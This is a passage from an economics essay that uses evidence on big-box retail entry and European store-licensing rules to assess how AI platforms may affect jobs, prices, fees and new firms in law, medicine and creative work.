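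Goldberg's figures are the kind of evidence the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg has said that AI images are substitutes for the human work used to train the models. But the study doesn't show that training on any particular artist's pictures caused the loss of sales. A generator trained entirely on licensed photographs could take the same sales from an illustrator whose work it never used.

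In a brief in the same litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues separately that a market for training licenses already exists, so a company that trains without a license deprives creators of a fee. This reasoning is partly circular, because creators are owed a fee only if training is not fair use, which is what the argument is meant to prove.

### Who gets paid

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* case, which a judge approved in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The payment is for pirated copies. The judge had ruled that training itself was legal, so a company that buys one copy of each book might owe its author nothing beyond the cover price.

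The settlement covers books, so it doesn't help the copywriters, translators and illustrators in the freelance studies. Licensing deals may not help them much either. Companies that own large collections, such as news publishers and stock image libraries, have sold licenses to AI companies, and an individual's share depends on their contract with the owner. Freelancers often sign over the copyright when a client pays, in which case any license fee would belong to the client.

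Paying creators would not necessarily protect their sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which creators receive part of the revenue from AI-generated work. Creators benefit as AI improves, but more buyers switch to AI, and consumers end up worse off. One plausible reason is that creators who earn money from AI sales have less to gain by competing with them. An illustrator who loses a $50 commission to AI but receives $10 from the AI sale is only $40 worse off, and so has less reason to cut the price to keep the client. In the model, creators regain some demand if getting the right result from AI takes enough effort.

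### Losses in the same line of work

The evidence on creative work most resembles the pattern around Washington, D.C., where big-box stores drove out independent shops that sold the same goods but not most others. Freelancers lost work in writing and translation, while Teutloff and colleagues found that demand grew for skills that AI complements or doesn't affect. Displacement is much clearer in creative work than in law or medicine.

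AI's entry into the image market differed from a supermarket's entry in two important ways. AI enlarged the image market far more than a supermarket could enlarge the market for food, which makes it closer to the retail clinics, where most visits were new. The new sellers of AI images were also mostly other artists using AI tools, not AI companies, so illustrators who lost sales often lost them to people in their own trade.

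## Which retail effects carry over to AI platforms, and which do not

A retail effect is likely to recur in a profession only if its cause is also present there. Large stores affected the places around them by taking rivals' sales, lowering prices, holding down pay and buying from distant suppliers. Each of these depended on a condition that law, medicine and creative work meet to different degrees.

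### Lost sales

Shops near a big-box store lost business when they sold the same goods and their customers could easily switch to it. Both conditions hold for creative work, since a chatbot writes the same kind of product description as a freelancer and a client needs nobody's permission to use it. Demand for freelance writing and translation has fallen.

Legal clients can switch to AI for only some of their work. They can represent themselves or use their own employees, but in most US states they can't hire an AI company as their lawyer. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies moved work from law firms to in-house lawyers, and law firms cut staff and changed how they set prices, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Legal fees then rose more slowly for over a decade. This shows how law firms respond when clients leave, but not how companies respond to better technology, because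 a shortage of credit caused the shift. The largest firms raised their rates sharply in 2025, so AI has probably not taken much of their work yet.

Patients can ask a chatbot for advice, but it can't write a prescription outside a pilot such as Utah's, and insurance gives them less reason to look for something cheaper. So patients can switch to a chatbot for questions they might once have taken to a doctor, but hardly at all for treatment. Doctors who already have more patients than they can see lose little even when some switch.

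### When rivals are also customers

A company that sells AI tools to law firms loses revenue if those firms shrink, which gives it a reason not to compete with them. Walmart had no such reason to avoid competing with local grocers, because it gained nothing from their survival.

The risk of losing subscriptions may not stop an AI platform from competing with its customers. Suppose 100 law firms each pay a platform $10,000 a year, and the platform could earn $50,000 a year by serving one firm's clients directly. If that firm cancelled its subscription, the platform would still gain $40,000 a year. It would lose money overall only if more than four other firms also left, and they can leave only if another supplier is about as good. Amazon was in a similar position with its marketplace sellers and still began selling some of their most popular products.

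### Lower prices and hours of work

Cheaper groceries helped shoppers but did little for grocery workers, because people don't eat much more when food is cheap. Professional workers would do better if lower prices brought in enough new clients to fill the hours AI saves.

Suppose AI cuts the hours needed per case by 40 percent, and firms cut their price by 30 percent. Multiplying the price cut by the elasticity is accurate only for small changes, so for a cut this large it is better to use:

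cases = original cases × 0.7^(−elasticity)

total hours = original hours × 0.6 × 0.7^(−elasticity)

The table shows the results for an industry that starts at 100 on each measure.

| Price elasticity of demand | Cases | Total hours | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 107 | 64 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 72 | 84 |
| 1 | 143 | 86 | 100 |
| 1.43 | 167 | 100 | 117 |
| 1.5 | 171 | 102 | 120 |

Hours stay the same when the elasticity is log(1/0.6) / log(1/0.7), or about 1.43. Between 1 and 1.43, firms' revenue rises but their staff's hours fall, so rising revenue at law firms doesn't show that junior staff's jobs are safe.

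The break-even elasticity also depends on how much of the saving firms pass on to clients. It is 1 if they cut the price by the full 40 percent, and 4.8 if they cut it by only 10 percent. If they don't cut the price at all, hours fall by 40 percent whatever the elasticity. The retail evidence isn't encouraging, because supermarkets near a new Supercenter cut their prices by little or nothing.

### How much more people would buy

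Evidence on how demand for legal services responds to price is limited. *A Note on the Elasticity of Demand for Legal Services* (Mabry, 1975) addressed the question. When one side in a dispute hires a lawyer, the other side may hire one too, so a price cut can raise total demand by more than each client's own response would suggest.

Schroeter, Smith and Cox (1987), in *Advertising and Competition in Routine Legal Service Markets*, estimated individual firms' elasticities for three routine services in 17 American metropolitan areas. A firm's elasticity can be much higher than the whole market's because some of the cases it gains come from other firms. Suppose one firm with 100 cases cuts its price by 10 percent and gains 20 more, 15 of them from other firms. Its elasticity is 2. If every firm made the same cut, they would not gain cases from one another. Each would gain only about five, so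 the market's elasticity would be about 0.5.

Maheshri and Winston (2014), in *An exploratory study of the pricing of legal services*, wrote that Americans spend about $200 billion a year on lawyers but that little is known about what determines the price. Many people face debt lawsuits without legal help, which suggests that households would buy much more of it if it were cheap. But nobody has shown that the elasticity is above 1.43, and companies may respond differently from households.

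The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to insurance plans in the 1970s, produced the best-known estimate of the elasticity for medical care, about 0.2. In the example, that elasticity would cut hours to 64 percent of the original. The estimate measures how patients respond to out-of-pocket prices, so it leaves out the effect of convenience, which probably attracted many people to retail clinics. It also matters less where patients are waiting for appointments, because doctors who need less time per visit can see more people.

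In the stock image market, total sales rose by 82 percent after AI images arrived, but prices hadn't changed, so the increase doesn't measure price elasticity. The example also assumes that people still do 60 percent of the original work on each case, which may not hold for creative work. If a client can get a finished page from a chatbot, people do none of the work, and even a huge increase in the number of pages creates no work for writers.

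### From power over pay to power over fees

AI platforms employ too few lawyers, doctors or illustrators to hold down pay in those professions as employers. But a company can influence pay at firms it doesn't own, as Wiltshire argues Walmart did by pressing its suppliers to cut costs. An AI platform that is a firm's main supplier could have a similar influence, since the more the firm pays for AI, the less it has left for its staff and owners.

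*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models this kind of power. In its main model, a single foreign company supplies AI to all the firms in an industry. It can charge each firm an access fee to use AI and a usage fee for each unit of work. Firms that adopt AI stop employing one group of workers, who then look for jobs in another industry. As that industry hires more of them, each additional worker is worth less to it, so their pay falls.

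The platform can raise its fees until a firm would do better by going back to human workers:

highest usage fee = cost per case without AI × (F / (F + access fee))^(1/(σ − 1)) − cost per case of the staff the firm keeps

F is the firm's other fixed costs, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms when prices differ.

Suppose a legal case takes 20 hours of a paralegal's time at $30 an hour, and an AI platform can do that work instead. If paralegals still earned $30, the platform could charge up to $600 per case. But after most firms have adopted AI, paralegals have fewer jobs to choose from, and their pay falls to $20. A firm could then go back to using a paralegal for $400 per case, so the platform can't charge more than that.

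The fee limit therefore depends on what displaced workers can earn elsewhere (their outside option). If they can easily find other good jobs, their pay stays high, and the platform can charge more because hiring a person is still expensive. If they can't, the limit is lower, but only because the workers earn less.

If the platform also charges an access fee of $19,000 a year to a firm with other fixed costs of $81,000, and σ is 3, the fraction in the formula is 0.81 and its square root is 0.9. The highest usage fee becomes $1,400 × 0.9 − $1,000, or $260. The platform can choose $400 per case with no access fee, $260 per case with a $19,000 access fee, or many combinations in between. If a regulator capped the usage fee at $260, the platform could recover some of the lost revenue by introducing the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators would have to control both fees.

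An access fee also reduces the number of firms, because each needs more revenue to cover its fixed costs. If clients' total spending stays the same, an industry of 100 firms shrinks to 81 in this example. The firms in the model are identical, but in reality a flat fee would hurt small practices most.

Higher fees can also hurt the workers AI has already displaced. In this model each firm either adopts AI fully or not at all, so a small fee increase doesn't lead firms to rehire workers, as a rise in the price of a machine often does. But it does raise the prices everyone pays, including displaced workers, whose pay has already fallen. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". In some versions of the model, displaced workers may avoid the second loss, for example if the industry that takes them in can't easily replace them with more skilled staff.

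The model is theoretical and assumes that the platform's profits leave the country. That assumption roughly fits a county whose law firms pay a company in another state, but not the United States as a whole, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

### Competing platforms and open models

The $400 limit in the example applies only if firms have one possible supplier. If a second company sells equally good AI for $50 per case, the first can't charge much more than $50. Law firms now have a choice, because four large companies launched similar legal products in 2026, and Anthropic's plugins come with a $20-a-month subscription.

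Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another alternative. Athey and Scott Morton mention Meta's Llama, and they think the arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that advances may be hard to protect from quick copying. They think open models and fast followers might prevent any one company from keeping its power over prices for long.

Competition between AI models protects a firm from high prices only if the firm can also switch suppliers for everything else it needs. AI products depend on chips, data, models and the software that delivers them, and a lack of competition in any one of these can keep the final price high. A law firm, for example, might easily swap one model for another but have only one or two possible suppliers for its database of court decisions.

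Going back to human workers may also become harder over time. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country that stops doing some kind of work may find the skills expensive to rebuild, which weakens its bargaining position with foreign suppliers. A law firm that hires no juniors for ten years would have the same problem. If few people still trained as paralegals and those who remained charged $40 an hour, the highest fee in the example would double to $800 per case.

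Large buyers should resist high fees more easily than small ones. Britain's health service buys for hundreds of thousands of clinicians, while a solo lawyer has to accept the listed price. Amazon's sellers show what could happen to small firms that depend on one platform, but law firms don't yet depend on any AI company to that extent.

### Money that used to stay local

When a law firm replaces junior staff with an AI subscription, the staff lose pay much as local producers lose orders when a big-box store opens. Less of this money leaves the area than in retail, at least while AI is cheap. Suppose a small-town law firm replaces a paralegal who earns $60,000 with software that costs $10,000. The paralegal loses $60,000, but only $10,000 leaves the town. The other $50,000 goes to the firm's partners as profit or to its clients as lower fees, and most of them probably live nearby. By contrast,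 when a grocer lost customers to Walmart and ordered less from the local bakery, the bakery lost the full value of those orders. If a platform with few competitors raised the price of the software to $50,000, the town would lose almost as much as the paralegal did, so the effect on local spending depends on the platform's power to raise prices.

Medical practices meet this condition less fully. They need nurses and doctors on site, so their clerical spending is the most likely to move. Suppliers of creative work were seldom local to begin with. When a company in Ohio stops hiring a translator in another country, the income is lost in the translator's town rather than in the company's. The translator's town also doesn't get the new store or cheaper groceries that come with big-box entry.

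### What entry rules did in France and Italy

Licensing rules keep AI companies out of some professional work. Several European countries have restricted large stores, and their experience gives some idea of what such barriers do.

In December 1973 France passed the Loi Royer to protect small shopkeepers. Anyone opening a store larger than 1,500 square meters, or 1,000 in smaller towns, then needed approval from a regional board. Shopkeepers and craftsmen held nine of the board's 20 seats, local politicians nine, and consumer representatives two. *Does Entry Regulation Hinder Job Creation?* (Bertrand and Kramarz, 2002) covers over 16,000 applications from 1975 to 1998, of which the boards approved about 40 percent.

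Bertrand and Kramarz tested whether French regions that approved more stores had more retail jobs four years later, a gap that allowed time for construction. Boards might have approved more stores where they expected growth, so the study also used election results as an instrumental variable for approvals. Shopkeepers tended to vote for the two main right-wing parties, which therefore had a reason to keep large stores out. Election results could also have affected jobs through other policies, but France sets most of those nationally. The approvals had no effect on jobs in hotels and restaurants, which also supports the method.

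By their estimate, a region that raised its approval rate from 30 to 50 percent would have about 7 percent more retail jobs. The estimated job gain from free entry ranges from 3 percent in food shops alone to 15 percent in all retail, depending on how many stores are assumed to have opened without the law. They also estimate that the same increase in the approval rate would lower food prices by about 1 percent.

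Strict boards helped small shops keep their share of retail workers, but they also protected large chains that were already there. In food retailing, an applicant was about 5 percent less likely to get approval if the board had already let a different chain into the same city.

The French job gains seem to conflict with Neumark and colleagues' estimate that a new Walmart eliminated about 150 retail jobs. Shoppers from neighboring towns probably don't explain the difference, because the French regions were large, averaging 600,000 people. The results may differ because French approvals brought in many competing chains, whereas Walmart was a single chain that needed unusually few workers for its sales.

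Italy's Bersani Law of 1998 left the rules for large stores to the regions, and most regions limited how much floor space new stores could add. *Entry Barriers in Retail Trade* (Schivardi and Viviano, 2009) compares provinces before and after the limits took effect in 2000. Officials told the researchers that they had used simple rules of thumb to set the limits, so the limits probably had little to do with how well local shops expected to do. The table compares a province with fairly strict limits to one with fairly loose limits (the 75th and 25th percentiles). "Larger retailers" are those with at least 20 workers, and every figure except the one for hours excludes retailers with 100 or more.

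| Outcome | Effect of stricter limits |
|---|---|
| Profit margins at larger retailers | +8 percent |
| Sales per hour worked at larger retailers | −3 percent |
| Hourly labor costs at larger retailers | +1 percent |
| Hours worked at larger retailers | −5 percent |
| Hours worked in all retail | No clear effect |
| Food prices | +0.3 percentage points |

The results for prices and profits probably carry over to the professions better than the results for jobs. A new hypermarket hires people, so keeping it out directly prevents some local hiring. Keeping an AI company out of law prevents almost no local hiring, but it may still let existing firms charge more and give them less reason to become efficient.

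Barriers can also change how a company enters instead of stopping it. Schivardi and Viviano cite British research in which limits on large stores didn't seem to help small independent shops, because the chains responded by opening smaller stores that competed directly with the independents. Similarly, AI companies that can't own an American law firm can sell to law firms or answer the public's questions.

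Liberal rules may not last either. The Italian region of Marche set no limit on large stores at first but suspended openings in December 2002 after more companies applied than it had expected. Piedmont, another region without a limit, did the same in 2005. Utah's supreme court also tightened its rules on who could offer legal services a few years after loosening them.

### Quality that buyers cannot judge

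The main argument for entry barriers in law and medicine is that licensing protects clients and patients who can't tell good advice from bad. The case for barriers in retail never depended on this argument.

Maheshri and Winston examined why some lawyers charge more than others, and found no evidence that barriers to legal practice protect poorly informed clients. Schivardi and Viviano also cite a study of pharmacies and physicians in Belgium, which concluded that entry restrictions greatly harmed consumers and weren't needed to ensure services were available. But availability doesn't guarantee quality. Both studies are also about human professionals, so they don't show what would happen if software or untrained people could do the same work.

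Poor information could slow AI's entry or make it more harmful. Patients who can't judge advice may stay with a doctor they trust, even if a cheaper AI service is just as good. Others may choose a cheaper one without knowing it is worse. The retail studies can't show which is more common.

### A product that keeps improving

A Supercenter sells roughly the same goods in its fifth year as in its first, so a shop that has survived five years next to one has probably already faced the worst of the competition. AI models improve every few months, so a profession that has lost little work so far might lose much more to the next model. Freelance translators' losses, for example, grew between 2022 and 2026.

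Improvements in AI also change the break-even elasticity. If a better model cuts the hours per case by 60 percent instead of 40, and firms still lower their price by only 30 percent, the break-even elasticity rises from 1.43 to 2.57. If competition makes firms cut the price by 60 percent too, it is 1. As AI improves, workers' hours will depend more on whether firms pass the savings on.

### Losses by occupation instead of county

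Walmart's effects were concentrated in the counties it entered, where its shoppers and its rivals' workers were often the same people. Someone who lost a day's pay each week could at least buy cheaper food. AI's effects are concentrated by occupation rather than by place, so a translator who loses half her clients gains almost nothing from cheap translation, while customers all over the world benefit.

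The two kinds of loss also call for different responses. A shop assistant could look for similar work in a county without a Supercenter, but a translator will find the same chatbots everywhere and may have to leave the occupation. That means giving up years of training, and perhaps a license, and competing with people already in the new occupation, whose pay may fall as a result. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that governments could spend more on work such as teaching and nursing and help displaced workers move into it.

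### Starting a small practice

Walmart kept its warehouses and computer systems to itself, but AI platforms sell their technology to anyone, including people who want to compete with large firms. AI could therefore increase the number of small practices even if it reduces jobs in existing ones.

In late 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized businesses in seven countries. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* (2025) reports that 31 percent used generative AI. Among the users, 29 percent said it helped them compete with larger companies, 83 percent said it hadn't changed how many staff they needed, and 14 percent said they relied less on outside contractors. Those contractors might include the freelancers and small practices that lose work to AI. These figures are based on owners' and managers' impressions, and the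 survey can't show how many new businesses AI helped to create.

In *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship*, an OECD review of experiments, Calvino, Reijerink and Samek (2025) discuss how AI can make it easier to start a business. They also find that its value depends on the task and the user's experience, and that researchers know little about its long-term effects on businesses.

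Two studies of new firms give more direct evidence. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used records of over 12 million new Chinese firms and divided the country into areas of about five square kilometers. After ChatGPT's release, areas where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s gained about five more new firms per quarter than other areas of the same city. Together, these gains equal 6 percent of all new firms in China. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, while fewer large firms started. Some founders might have registered in these areas instead of nearby ones, which would make the national figure too high. The study found little effect when it used patents unrelated to AI, so the result doesn't just reflect inventive neighborhoods.

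In the United States, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that industries more exposed to AI had 20 percent more start-ups than less exposed ones after ChatGPT appeared. Total employment in new firms rose by 7 percent. But in a separate database of innovative start-ups, new firms in exposed industries had 25 percent fewer employees. If the 20 and 25 percent figures applied to the same firms, their total employment would fall by 10 percent (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9), so the gain in jobs is less certain than the gain in firms. Founders increasingly came from occupations exposed to AI, and they don't seem to have left because their old employers were shrinking.

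Having AI doesn't make someone good at running a business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an experiment in Kenya that gave some small-business owners an AI adviser and others a training guide. The adviser made almost no difference on average, because it raised sales and profits for some owners but not for others, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Small firms also still use AI far less than large ones. In OECD countries, the share of firms using it rose between 2023 and 2025 from 7 to 17.5 percent among small firms and from 30.4 to 52.1 percent among large ones, according to the International Council for Small Business. Small firms' share grew faster in proportion, but the gap widened from 23 to 35 percentage points.

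In Athey and Scott Morton's model, AI would increase the number of practices if it saved each one more than the platform's access fee. For a given amount of client spending, the number of firms is inversely proportional to each firm's fixed costs, including the fee. Suppose a solo lawyer has fixed costs of $81,000 a year, including $30,000 for a part-time assistant. If AI does the assistant's work for $6,000, fixed costs fall to $57,000, and the same client spending can support 42 percent more practices. Each would take in 30 percent less revenue, and the assistants would need other jobs. If the platform charged $30,000 instead, the number of practices wouldn't change.

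AI doesn't reduce the cost of a law or medical degree, so the number of practices should grow least in those professions. Almost anyone can start doing creative work, and the number of active artists on the stock image marketplace rose by nearly half. Newcomers benefited, but established artists had to share the market with them.

### The conditions in each field

The verdicts below are predictions from the retail evidence, except where they mention losses or gains that researchers have already measured.

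| Channel | Retail finding | Condition | Law | Medicine | Creative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Nearby shops selling the same goods lost customers, and some closed | Buyers can easily switch to a close substitute | Partly met: clients can represent themselves or work in-house | Mostly unmet: patients can switch for advice but rarely for treatment | Met: freelancers have already lost work |
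| Lower prices | Walmart was about 10 percent cheaper, but rivals cut prices little or not at all | Sellers pass on savings; to protect jobs, buyers must also buy much more | Likely for routine work, unlikely for large disputes; effect on hours unknown | Depends on insurers; hours should hold up where doctors are scarce | Met for buyers, but much of the new demand goes to AI-made work |
| Power over pay | Modest evidence that Walmart held wages down | Workers have few other employers, or firms have few other AI suppliers | Unlikely for pay; possible for fees, especially at small firms | Unlikely for pay; large health systems can resist high fees | Unlikely for pay; possible for fees if artists come to depend on one tool |
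| Purchases moved from local suppliers | Local goods producers lost jobs | Existing firms spend locally and the entrant does not | Met for junior staff, though little money leaves while AI is cheap | Partly met, mainly for clerical work | Money moves to AI companies, but few suppliers were local |
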